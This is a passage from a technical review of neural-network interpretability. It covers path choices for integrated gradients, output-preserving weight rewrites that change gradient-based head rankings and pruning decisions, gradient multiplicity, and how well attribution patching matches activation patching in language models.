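Salek and Enguehard also propose a stricter form of completeness that rules out cancellation between features, and they prove that under their metric it holds exactly when the path is a geodesic. But changing the path can't remove every kind of cancellation. For a linear function, all paths give the same attributions, so x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1) with a zero baseline always gives (3, −1).

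A Jacobian doesn't always determine a geodesic either. For a single output with gradient g, the natural inner product is ggᵀ, and the length of a curve is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it. All curves along which the output never reverses direction have the same minimal length. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), these curves include all monotone paths, so the attributions could be anything from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Adding a multiple of the identity matrix would bring back the dependence on coordinates, as it did for the Fisher matrix.

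Letting the path depend on the network also breaks linearity. The geodesic for f + g may differ from those for f and g, so the uniqueness theorems no longer apply. The same is true of Guided Integrated Gradients, which steers around regions with large gradients to reduce noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Guided Integrated Gradients among many variants, along with Blur-IG, whose path gradually blurs the image.

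The path can also be based on knowledge of the data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a causal graph, so that when one feature changes along the path, the features it causes change too. The method satisfies implementation invariance as long as the graph and its mechanisms stay fixed. The paper defends this condition by arguing that a different graph should give different attributions.

Integrating along a curve that is the same in all coordinates fixes the problem in the amplitude example, since each feature's share no longer depends on whether we record amplitude or power. It doesn't help when a change of coordinates mixes features. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the straight line was already the same curve in both bases, but the attributions still changed from (½, ½) to (1, 0).

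## Experiments that rewrite a network without changing its outputs

The derivations show which measures can change with the basis, but not whether the change is large enough to alter anyone's conclusions. To find out, researchers rewrite a trained network, check that its outputs are unchanged, and recompute the measure. They compare the numbers, the rankings and any decisions based on them. As a control, they repeat the comparison with a measure that the rewrite can't affect. Kim, whose audit is the largest experiment discussed here, discards any run in which the outputs change by more than rounding error. A measure that stays the same in these experiments could still change under a rewrite that nobody has tried.

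### Shifting the input

In an early test of this kind, recounted by Kim, Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2019 that some saliency methods change their results when a constant is added to every input, even though the network's output stays the same. Suppose a camera adds a fixed vector c to every image. If the first layer computes Wx + b, replacing b with b − Wc cancels the shift, so the network gives the same output for the same scene.

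A network that computes x₁ − x₂ outputs 2 at (1, −1). If we add 2 to the first input and change the network to x₁ − x₂ − 2 to compensate, the input becomes (3, −1) and the output is still 2. The gradient is still (1, −1), but gradient times input fails by changing from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Integrated gradients and single-feature ablation fail in the same way if the baseline stays at zero. If the baseline moves to (2, 0) with the data, both give (1, 1) again.

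The same algebra applies to any network. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass the test, but gradient times input fails because it always measures the input from zero. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ablation are guaranteed to pass only if their baseline shifts with the data, as the dataset mean does.

After the shift, zero represents a different image, so I would not call the failures errors in the attribution formulas. The test is useful for catching people who use a zero baseline without asking what it represents.

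### Which rewrites are exact

The table lists the main ways to rewrite a network's weights without changing its function. Any biases change along with the weights that feed the same activation.

| Part of the network | Rewrite | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU unit | Multiply incoming weights by c and outgoing weights by 1/c | c must be positive |
| Hidden units of a layer | Reorder the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights | None within an ordinary dense layer |
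| Query and key weights of an attention head | Multiply queries by c and keys by 1/c, or mix coordinates with a matrix and undo it | Position encoding can limit the mixing |
| Value and output weights of an attention head | Mix the value coordinates with any invertible matrix and undo it in the output weights | Heads that share values must share the matrix |
| SwiGLU channel | Multiply the "up" weights by c and the "down" weights by 1/c | The gate weights stay as they are |
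| Low-rank adapter BA | Replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A | G must be invertible |
| Residual stream | Change every matrix that reads from it or writes to it | Depends on the normalisation |

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trainable update to a weight matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices.

The restriction on queries and keys comes from rotary position encoding, which many language models use. It groups a head's query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the word's position. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, finds that each pair can have its own rotation and its own positive scale, because both commute with the position-dependent rotation. A head with 128 coordinates therefore has 64 free angles and 64 free scales, whereas Kim states that only a single scale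 factor per head is available. Without rotary encoding, any invertible matrix is allowed.

### Why papers disagree about the residual stream

Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream vector, so changing the stream's basis requires coordinated changes to the weights across layers. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, list the change to each weight for a rotation R, which turns the stream's row vector x into xRᵀ. The embeddings must produce rotated vectors. Each matrix that reads from the stream (queries, keys, values, the first matrix of each feed-forward block, and the output scores) must undo the rotation, and each matrix that writes to the stream must apply it. All layers must use the same R, since otherwise the additions would combine vectors from different bases.

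Gong and colleagues allow any rotation in a transformer with RMSNorm. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, allows only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. They differ because Gong and colleagues define RMSNorm without a gain, while Sweeney keeps the gain, a list of numbers by which RMSNorm usually multiplies the coordinates after rescaling the vector.

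Gains of 2 and 1 on two coordinates form the matrix diag(2, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, this matrix has 1.5 in both diagonal entries and −0.5 in the others. RMSNorm stores only one gain per coordinate, so it cannot represent the −0.5 entries. A signed permutation avoids the problem because it keeps a diagonal matrix diagonal. Sweeney proves that no other rotation or reflection keeps the gain matrices of all the normalisers diagonal, provided that no two coordinates have equal gains throughout the network. In five public checkpoints, he found ties involving up to 345 coordinates within single layers, but no pair of coordinates was tied in every layer.

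Multiplying each RMSNorm gain into the next weight matrix and setting every stored gain to 1 leaves the outputs unchanged, and any rotation then leaves them exactly unchanged too. The result is still an ordinary RMSNorm transformer, because 1 is a permissible gain. The exception is a model that uses one matrix for both its input embeddings and its output scores, since folding the last gain into the output side would make the two differ. Sweeney's restriction is therefore the right one for moving a list of coordinates or an optimiser's stored state between two versions of a network, but rotations also count when the question is whether a single coordinate is a property of the function.

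Sweeney finds that LayerNorm with its gains in place allows only permutations and a single sign flip applied to all coordinates. Gong and colleagues say that any shared rotation is exact once the gains are 1, but this also requires folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction into neighbouring weights. In their test on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters, switching from RMSNorm to LayerNorm shifted the predictions only very slightly. This result is a poor guide to trained models, because when Sweeney flipped the signs of separate coordinates in GPT-2, a trained LayerNorm model, the output scores changed by as much as 105.8. Permitted rewrites of seven other models changed their output scores by at most 0.00013.

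A ranking of coordinates can be recovered after a signed permutation if one has kept a record of the permutation. In one of Sweeney's tests, steering a model along a stored direction had the same effect before and after the rewrite, to within 0.0001, but the ten highest-ranked coordinates had no index numbers in common with the original ten. Mapping the index numbers back restores the original list. For gradient times activation the signs cancel, so only the reordering matters. In other uses, leaving out the sign flips can greatly reduce accuracy. A LoRA adapter for sentiment classification had an accuracy of 94.5% on the original model and 94.4% when Sweeney moved it correctly to a rewritten one. With the right reordering but no sign flips, its accuracy was 52.3%.

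### Kim's audit

Kim tested how much rescaling attention heads affects conclusions drawn from the gradients of their weights. His main experiment used public classifiers based on DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, fine-tuned on four language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Each layer has 12 heads. He multiplied each head's query weights by a different factor between 0.125 and 10 and divided its key weights by the same factor, or did the same with its value and output weights. He then ranked the heads by the length of the loss gradient with respect to the two rescaled matrices.

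In 66 such audits, the rewrite changed no predictions and moved no output score by more than 0.000015. In the median audit, only one of the top three heads was still in the top three after the rewrite, which is also the median overlap between two sets of three heads drawn at random from twelve. Some layers kept the same top three, while others kept none of them.

Kim also proves that suitable scales can produce any ranking. If a and b are the squared lengths of a head's two gradients, rescaling by c changes its squared score to

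S² = ac² + b/c².

The squared score has a minimum of 2√(ab) but no maximum as c varies. Any chosen ranking can therefore be produced by giving each head a target score, in the desired order and all above the heads' minimum scores, and solving for each c. For example, at c = 1, a head with a = b = 1 has a squared score of 2 and a head with a = b = 9 has a squared score of 18. Setting c = 5 for the first head raises its squared score to 25.04 and ranks it above the second. The proof requires that both gradients be nonzero and that each head can have its own scale. On a trained DistilBERT layer, Kim used this construction to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads with scales between 0.159 and 4.53, without changing any predictions.

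Kim rescaled the heads in every layer, ranked all 144 together, and pruned the 22 with the smallest gradients. The most striking result came from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Pruning based on the original coordinates reduced its accuracy from 95.18% to 50.92%, about chance, while pruning based on the rescaled coordinates reduced it only to 94.84%. Eighteen of the 22 removed heads were the same in both cases. Pruning based on the original coordinates removed every head in the final layer, while pruning based on the rescaled ones left two.

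This was the largest gap in 14 audits that pruned across all layers, and it was not typical. It shows that there is no special reason to expect good pruning decisions from a model's original coordinates. It doesn't show that the rescaled coordinates were better in general, since the scales were arbitrary.

Other models gave similar results:

- **Image classification.** Kim removed the 22 highest-ranked heads of a vision transformer. Accuracy was 15.75% with the original ranking and 89.62% with the rescaled one.
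- **Language models.** The median overlap of the top three heads was 1/3 in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, and 1/2 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.
- **Adapters.** In six LoRA adapters, the median overlap of the 12 highest-ranked components was 0.42 for three of the adapters and 0.33 for the other three.

Differentially private training also depends on gradient lengths. It shortens an example's gradient when it is longer than a threshold, to limit what the model can reveal about that example. In the 66 main audits, the rewrite moved a median of 20.8% of examples from one side of the threshold to the other.

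The input gradient served as a control on the vision transformer. Its direction was almost identical after the rewrite, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998 for each of 32 images.

### Scores that survive

Kim tests several replacements for the raw gradient length. We can check most of them on the one-unit network from the background section, whose output is kw(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, −1), the partial derivatives with respect to w and k are (2, 2) when (w, k) = (1, 1), and (1, 4) when (w, k) = (2, ½).

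| Score | With (1, 1) | With (2, ½) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the gradient | 2.83 | 4.12 |
| Each weight times its derivative | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Length of the gradient after balancing w and k | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Derivative with respect to the product kw | 2 | 2 |
| Change in output on ablating the unit | 2 | 2 |

Balancing rescales each pair so that its two weight matrices have equal norms before the gradient is computed, and it needs no extra gradient computations. Multiplying the norm of each matrix by the norm of its gradient takes about as little compute. Ablating each head is more direct but slower. All three methods gave a top-three overlap of 1 in all 66 audits. This follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the code was right.

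Ablation scores are less robust to rewrites that mix coordinates. In a LoRA adapter, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged but can turn one component into a combination of several. Kim proves that deleting a given component can then change BA by any amount from its smallest nonzero singular value upwards, depending on G. Ablation therefore doesn't avoid dependence on the basis when the basis determines what is ablated.

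His remedy for this case generalises the derivative with respect to kw. It measures the gradient with respect to the whole product BA, counting only changes to BA that its two factors can produce, and can be computed from the factors and their gradients. The choice of invertible G does not affect it. However, it scores only the whole product, not the individual components, which have no meaning independent of the basis.

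Several common pruning scores avoid the simple rescaling problem. One measures a head's effect by multiplying its output by a scalar and differentiating with respect to that scalar. Another multiplies activations by their gradients, so the factors c and 1/c cancel. Kim's results for raw gradient lengths therefore don't apply to these scores, which limits how much of the pruning literature those results call into question.

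An invariant score isn't necessarily useful. After balancing, both versions of the ELECTRA model lose the same heads, but those could still be the wrong ones to remove. Bento describes an invariant statistic that does carry information. It uses only the product of a head's query and key weights, and measures how strongly that product depends on the distance between two words. In four language models, it had a rank correlation of between −0.55 and −0.74 with a test for induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same word earlier. Rewrites within the head leave the statistic unchanged, but folding a normaliser's gain into the query and key weights can change it, even though this also preserves the network's outputs.

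### Are the rewrites too artificial?

Multiplying a trained network's query weights by 10 is artificial. Kim measured the imbalance already present in eight public checkpoints, and equalising the norms in each pair required scales of only 0.837 to 1.077. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs hardly changed its imbalance. A theoretical reason to expect this is that, under idealised gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between the squared norms of such a pair stays constant, so a pair that starts small and balanced remains nearly balanced.

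A scale of 0.837 changes a head's score by at most 19%, so it can reorder only heads whose scores were already fairly close. Kim's mildest rewrites used scales from 0.5 to 2, a much wider range than the checkpoints needed. Even so, the mean top-three overlap on DistilBERT was 0.787, compared with 0.512 for scales from 0.125 to 10. On the other classifiers, the mildest rewrites gave means of 0.556 to 0.736.

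One of his results does bear on natural imbalance. He pruned a RoBERTa model over four rounds, recomputing the gradients each time, and reached an accuracy of 89.22% in the original coordinates and 88.24% after balancing. Balancing doesn't change the function, so it must have changed which heads he removed. But the two accuracies differ by only four of 408 examples.

The better defence of the large scales is that engineers rewrite networks to compress them. Some methods for storing weights at lower precision first equalise the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers, or move scale from activations into weights. Another compression method rotates the residual stream before deleting part of it. Kim says compression pipelines routinely combine such steps with pruning or rank allocation based on gradients. His audits use scales he chose, so they don't show how often a real pipeline would reach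 a different decision.

By Karasan's standard for hidden features, raw gradient lengths are not evidence of what a model has learned, even if the rewrites are unlikely to occur. They are less suspect as a rough guide to pruning freshly trained checkpoints, because the pairs are naturally close to balanced. Anyone who uses them should still balance the pairs, since this takes almost no effort.

### Different functions that agree on the data

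An exact rewrite gives the same output for every possible input, so it can't change the input gradient. But two networks that agree only on the inputs people use can have very different input gradients.

Suppose an input x is a pixel value and is always a whole number. The functions f(x) and f(x) + sin(πx) are then equal for every possible image, because sin(πx) is zero at whole numbers. Finite differences between whole-number inputs are therefore the same for both functions, but their slopes at those inputs differ by π.

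Integrated gradients can also differ, because its path passes through fractional values. Adding x₂ sin(πx₁) to a function leaves its output unchanged at every whole-number input. But it moves 0.64 in attribution from x₁ to x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Ablation to zero and the Shapley value don't change, because here they evaluate the function only at whole-number inputs.

Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, calls this gradient multiplicity. He argues that training evaluates a network on its outputs, while interpretability often relies on its gradients and features, which the outputs don't determine. He thinks this explains many of the cases in which researchers have manipulated gradients at will or found them unfaithful to a model's behaviour. A reader's comment on the post specifies that the models responsible for this problem agree on almost all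 inputs of interest but differ on unlikely ones, such as images with arbitrary changes to their pixels. The gradient includes directions of change that lead to such inputs.

His remedy is to train the network to be robust, so that its function is as smooth as possible. A simple argument suggests why this should help. Suppose two functions of one variable agree at two points a distance d apart, and neither function's slope changes by more than K per unit of distance. Their slopes between those points can then differ by at most Kd. Smoother functions and denser data both tighten the bound. Image data, however, vary in only some directions, and the bound doesn't apply to the others. Training for smoothness tends to make the gradient small in those other directions, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't follow from the data.

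As evidence, Srinivas cites a 2023 paper he wrote with Sebastian Bordt, and says that smoothness makes gradients more "perceptually aligned", meaning that they look more like something a person would recognise. The post gives no measurements. More recognisable gradients would show that the gradients had gained structure, but not that two separately trained smooth networks would have the same gradients. Comparing the gradients of two such networks would test multiplicity more directly. Smoothness training also produces a new network, so it can't help explain an existing one.

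Srinivas makes a parallel argument about features. An invertible transformation can make a layer's activations unintelligible without changing what the network does, so the features people find there may be arbitrary. He acknowledges claims that architecture favours certain axes and that concepts correspond to directions, but he considers such structure accidental and too unreliable to base interpretability on. Here too, he would prefer to regularise networks during training, though he leaves open which regularisers would work.

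The analogy between choosing among functions that agree on the data and choosing among exact rewrites is limited, because smoothness can help only with the first. Exact rewrites all compute the same function, so they are equally smooth. A regulariser that fixes the features must therefore depend on the weights or the activations. The standard penalty on the sum of squared weights removes some of the freedom. For a query–key pair, the sum is smallest when the two matrices have equal norms, so the penalty favours the balanced version. But a rotation of the residual stream leaves the sum unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favour any particular set of axes there.

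## Experiments that check gradient estimates against interventions

Rewriting a network shows whether a measure depends on the coordinates, but not whether a gradient predicts the effect of actually changing the activations. Most experiments that test such predictions use activation patching on language models.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use one that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and another that does the same for Beijing. To measure how much one component of the model contributes to the answer "Spain":

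1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt (the clean prompt) and record a score, such as the log-probability of "Spain".
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt and store every component's activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the score in step 1 from the new score.

The first two steps take one forward pass each, however many components are tested, but the third takes a separate forward pass for each component, so testing N components takes N + 2 forward passes per pair of prompts. If each component is a single neuron at a single token position, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion components for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

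In 2022, Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, a shortcut that keeps the first two steps and replaces the others with a gradient. The estimated effect of a patch is g · δ, the first-order Taylor term. Here δ is the stored activation minus the clean one, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, computed on the clean prompt. One backward pass gives g for every component, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

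The gradient estimate depends on the starting point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) works in the other direction, patching clean activations into a run on the altered prompt. For the saturation function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the estimated effect is 0 when moving from x = 2 to x = 0, and 2 when moving from x = 0 to x = 2. The actual change has a size of 1 in both directions.

### Every pair of features in two layers

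Gradients save the most computation when we measure connections between features. Suppose two adjacent layers have 1,000 features each, and we want to know how much each earlier feature j affects the network's output through each later feature i. Measuring this exactly takes one forward pass per pair, or a million in total. Each pass replaces the value of feature j and lets feature i respond, while keeping every other later feature at its original value.

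The gradient estimate multiplies the displacement of feature j by the derivative of feature i with respect to feature j and by the derivative of the output with respect to feature i. With 1,000 later features, computing these derivatives takes 1,001 backward passes, one for each later feature and one for the output. Integrated gradients repeats these passes at every step on the path.

The saving disappears if we only want the effect of feature j on the value of feature i, as in the interaction maps of Bushnaq and colleagues. A single forward pass with feature j ablated gives the change in every later feature, so 1,000 ablations cover all the pairs.

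In a transformer, one backward pass can provide the gradients needed to score every connection between components. Each component reads from the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier outputs, so changing one of those outputs changes the later component's input by the same vector. The connection's score is therefore the change in the earlier output times the gradient at the later component's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) calls this edge attribution patching and uses it to find circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that carry out a particular task.

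### The first comparisons

Syed and colleagues tested the method on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already identified. On two of them, it recovered the known connections better than Automated Circuit Discovery, a much slower method based on activation patching. On the third, a version of Automated Circuit Discovery did better.

Accurate estimates don't explain this success. On one task, in which a small model completed the documentation of a Python function, Syed and colleagues compared the attribution patching and activation patching scores for each connection and found an R² of only 0.27. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that attribution patching overstates effects by about a factor of two. But a weak correlation flattens a least-squares line whichever variable is on which axis. Swapping the axes here gives a slope of about 0.51, which would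 suggest that activation patching overstates effects instead. The two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so the typical size of the estimates was about right and the errors were in individual connections.

Kramár and colleagues ranked components by estimated effect, measured their true effects in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the largest ones. Overestimates do little harm because the exact measurement corrects them, but an important component with a tiny estimate is measured late or not at all. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including ones that patch groups of components together. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. They did not test how close the estimated sizes were to the true ones.

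*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that Hanna and colleagues dealt with near-zero gradients in 2024 by applying integrated gradients along the line between the two inputs. Using m points on the line takes m times as many backward passes, but each pass still covers every connection. Moving the whole input changes all the activations together, as in conductance, so the result includes the effects of changes in other components. Adding more points won't necessarily bring it closer to the effect of patching one connection alone.

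Practical experience with these approximations is mixed. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses the integrated-gradients version throughout. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies the errors language models make with balanced parentheses, found that preliminary circuits from approximations such as edge attribution patching didn't account for enough of the model's performance. Its final circuits come from activation patching.

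### Accuracy by component and model

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient estimates with activation patching in eight models on indirect-object identification. In this task, the model must complete a sentence like "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the name that appeared only once. The paper also tested relevance patching, which multiplies the same displacement by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the gradient. In practice, this means computing the gradient with each normaliser's divisor and each activation function's gate frozen. Golden did much the same, but also froze the attention weights.

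The table gives the correlation with activation patching for five of the models, computed on 100 pairs of prompts and rounded to two decimal places. MLP layers are the feed-forward layers between attention layers.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Relevance | Attention outputs: gradient | Relevance | MLP outputs: gradient | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
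| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Gradients did well on attention outputs in six of the eight models, with correlations of about 0.88 or higher. They did worse on the residual stream than on attention outputs in every model except GPT-2 Large. On MLP outputs, their accuracy varied widely between models. Relevance patching matched the interventions more closely than gradients did in every case except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Qwen2-7B, the largest model, had the lowest relevance correlations for all three kinds of component, but it was the only model of that size, so the cause could be size or some other feature of the model.

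A high correlation can hide large errors, since an estimate that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. Zhang and Wang instead average the error over the five components with the largest true effects, then divide it by the range of true effects across components. They cover 14 combinations of model and task, mostly for attention heads. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, recalling a fact, and completing a span of years with a later year ("greater-than"). Two of the columns below show corrections, which the next subsection explains.

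| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | The same in five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, greater-than | 7.41% | 0.62% | – | – |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
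| Gemma 2 2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – |

Attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69% across the 14 combinations and depended more on the task than on model size. All the factual tasks had errors above 40%. The corruption in the factual tasks was a random word in a fixed position, whereas for indirect objects it was a swapped name, so the difference could come from the type of corruption as well as the task.

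The effects of smaller components seem to be easier to estimate with gradients, because a single neuron only slightly changes the residual stream that later layers receive. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimated effects for the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, then replaced the largest estimates with exact measurements until the remaining error was 1% of the total effect. For subject-verb agreement, 32 exact measurements were enough, while indirect objects required 2,416 and factual recall required 5,664.

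Agreement between attribution patching and activation patching on language models may not carry over to related systems. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies both methods to π0.5, which controls a robot from images and written instructions. The correlation between their results was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. For instructions with altered directions, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect, but activation patching gave a negative one.

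### Causes of error and their repairs

An attention head turns its scores into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. If one score changes and the others stay fixed, its weight follows a sigmoid curve. Suppose a word's score starts 6 above the level at which its weight would be ½, and a patch moves it to 2 below that level. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at the starting point is so small that the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys in saturated heads like this one.

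They fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, they would multiply the true fall in the attention weight, 0.88, by the gradient with respect to that weight. Like DeepLIFT, this method uses a finite difference for one nonlinear step. Applying it to all the queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

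Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output is nearly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, averaging the absolute estimates over all the layers, and rescaling slightly. In a model with 36 layers, if the indirect effect passes through just one of them, the estimate rises from 0.001 to about 0.03, which is still too small but makes the component much harder to overlook. The method adds one backward pass per layer. It helps less when averaging over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.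 As evidence of cancellation, they report the three neurons with the largest misses that the method corrected. Two had direct effects of 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

Nanda warned that normalisation would be a problem when patching the whole residual stream. Suppose a normaliser divides a vector by its length, and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both vectors have length 1, so the output changes by (−1, 1). The gradient at (1, 0) predicts a change of (0, 1), which omits the component the patch removes, because shrinking a vector doesn't change its normalised version. Nanda recommended freezing the divisor, which gives (−1, 1) exactly, and relevance patching also freezes it.

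One experiment counts against normalisation as the main cause of the error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and with a control fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate without LayerNorm. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues improved accuracy on the residual stream by freezing the normalisers and the activation functions together, so the improvement may have come mostly from the activation functions.

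Freezing an activation function's gate can help with a large patch even though it is worse for a small one. For the Swish unit in the section on derivations, the frozen slope was less accurate than the true slope for a step of 0.1. For larger steps the order reverses:

| | From 2 to −2 | From −2 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual change | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Predicted from the true slope | −4.36 | −0.36 |
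| Predicted from the frozen slope | −3.52 | 0.48 |

The frozen slope is the average slope between zero and the starting point, so it reflects the function's behavior over part of the distance. It can still be inaccurate, and both predictions here are poor.

Zhang and Wang handle large displacements in general by adding the second-order Taylor term ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the component's activation. They don't need to compute H itself, because differentiating g · δ gives Hδ, and half the dot product of Hδ with δ is the correction. When the displacement is too large for one correction, they split it into K equal steps and correct each in turn. Under a smoothness assumption, this limits the error to a constant multiple of 1/K².

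The error in a component's gradient estimate comes mainly from the curvature of the rest of the network. In three families of models, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

The gains in the table are uneven. The paper's text reports that a single correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%, but only one of the 14 combinations in the main comparison improved by more than 62%. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error.

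The results for integrated gradients are also puzzling. For one component, the gradient integrated from the old activation to the new one equals the exact effect, so the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.77% with about 40. Either the score varies too sharply along the path for 40 steps to capture, or the two calculations differ in something other than step size, such as numerical precision. Part of the error in the table may therefore not come from gradients being local.

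The correction also takes more computation than patching the head exactly. By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while exact patching takes a single forward pass. Several heads can share the first backward pass, but each needs its own second one. The correction may be less useful than the warning signal, which is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its second-order term was 1.32 times its estimate, well above the 0.3 threshold for treating an estimate as suspect. On Pythia-410M, flagging components above that threshold caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors. Computing the signal takes about as much work as the correction, so it also takes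 more computation than exact patching unless one can estimate it for many components together.

Zhang and colleagues use the computation for exact patches instead. They found that, on a single prompt, the errors for most components share a sign. They patch a small representative sample of neurons, take the median error, and shift the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by that amount. They use the remaining computation to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error on Gemma 2 9B by 17–26%, compared with using the same computing time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of a layer's neurons, it lowered the error by 14–18%. The sample has to be representative, because choosing the shift from the errors of the largest estimates gave a worse result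 in eight of nine settings.

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove these errors, because the error for a given component tends to have the same sign across prompts. On factual recall, Zhang and colleagues measured the errors in the estimates for some attention heads on earlier prompts, then subtracted them from the average estimated effects on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75–79% in two Qwen models. On indirect objects, the same procedure increased the error by 52% in one of those models, so a correction learned on some prompts needs to be checked on others.

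### Moving an activation by increasing distances

A full patch compares only two points, so moving the activation part of the way can show where a gradient estimate goes wrong. Syed and colleagues did this for the connection with the most extreme attribution in the Python task. The score rose more slowly as the activation moved further, so extrapolating from the gradient at the clean activation overestimated the actual effect. Other connections with outlying attributions showed the same pattern. These connections aren't a fair sample of the errors, though, because selecting for extreme estimates tends to select overestimates.

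The opposite shape is flat near the real activation and steep further out. Researchers have reported such plateaus when pushing GPT-2's residual stream away from real activation vectors. The plateaus were longer in random directions than in directions towards other real activation vectors.

Some of that flatness comes from the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, a random displacement typically has about 1/√768, or 1/28, of the first-order effect of an equally long displacement along the gradient. A random direction would therefore look flat even in a linear network. A fair test compares random and chosen directions with the same first-order effect, or checks whether the slope along one direction increases with distance.

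The measure of change can also produce a flat start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output is zero at the starting point and never negative, so its gradient there is zero in every direction. Syed and colleagues avoid this measure because it would give every connection an attribution of zero. For small displacements the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so its graph starts out flat whether or not the network has a plateau. Evidence of a plateau therefore requires the divergence to grow much faster than this at some point, for instance by far more than a factor of four when the distance doubles.

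As with the saturation function, a zero gradient inside a real plateau isn't evidence that the network ignores the feature. Robustness to small errors in a feature is useful when the network's output depends on that feature, and the saturated attention head above is important even though its response is flat. Measuring the distance to the plateau's edge would require finite steps in directions relevant to the question.

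### Why parameter decomposition changed its measure

The same difficulty arises when the components are parts of the weights. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which should be necessary for any one input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input. It then ran the network with only the highest-scoring components and trained them so that the output stayed close to the original network's output.

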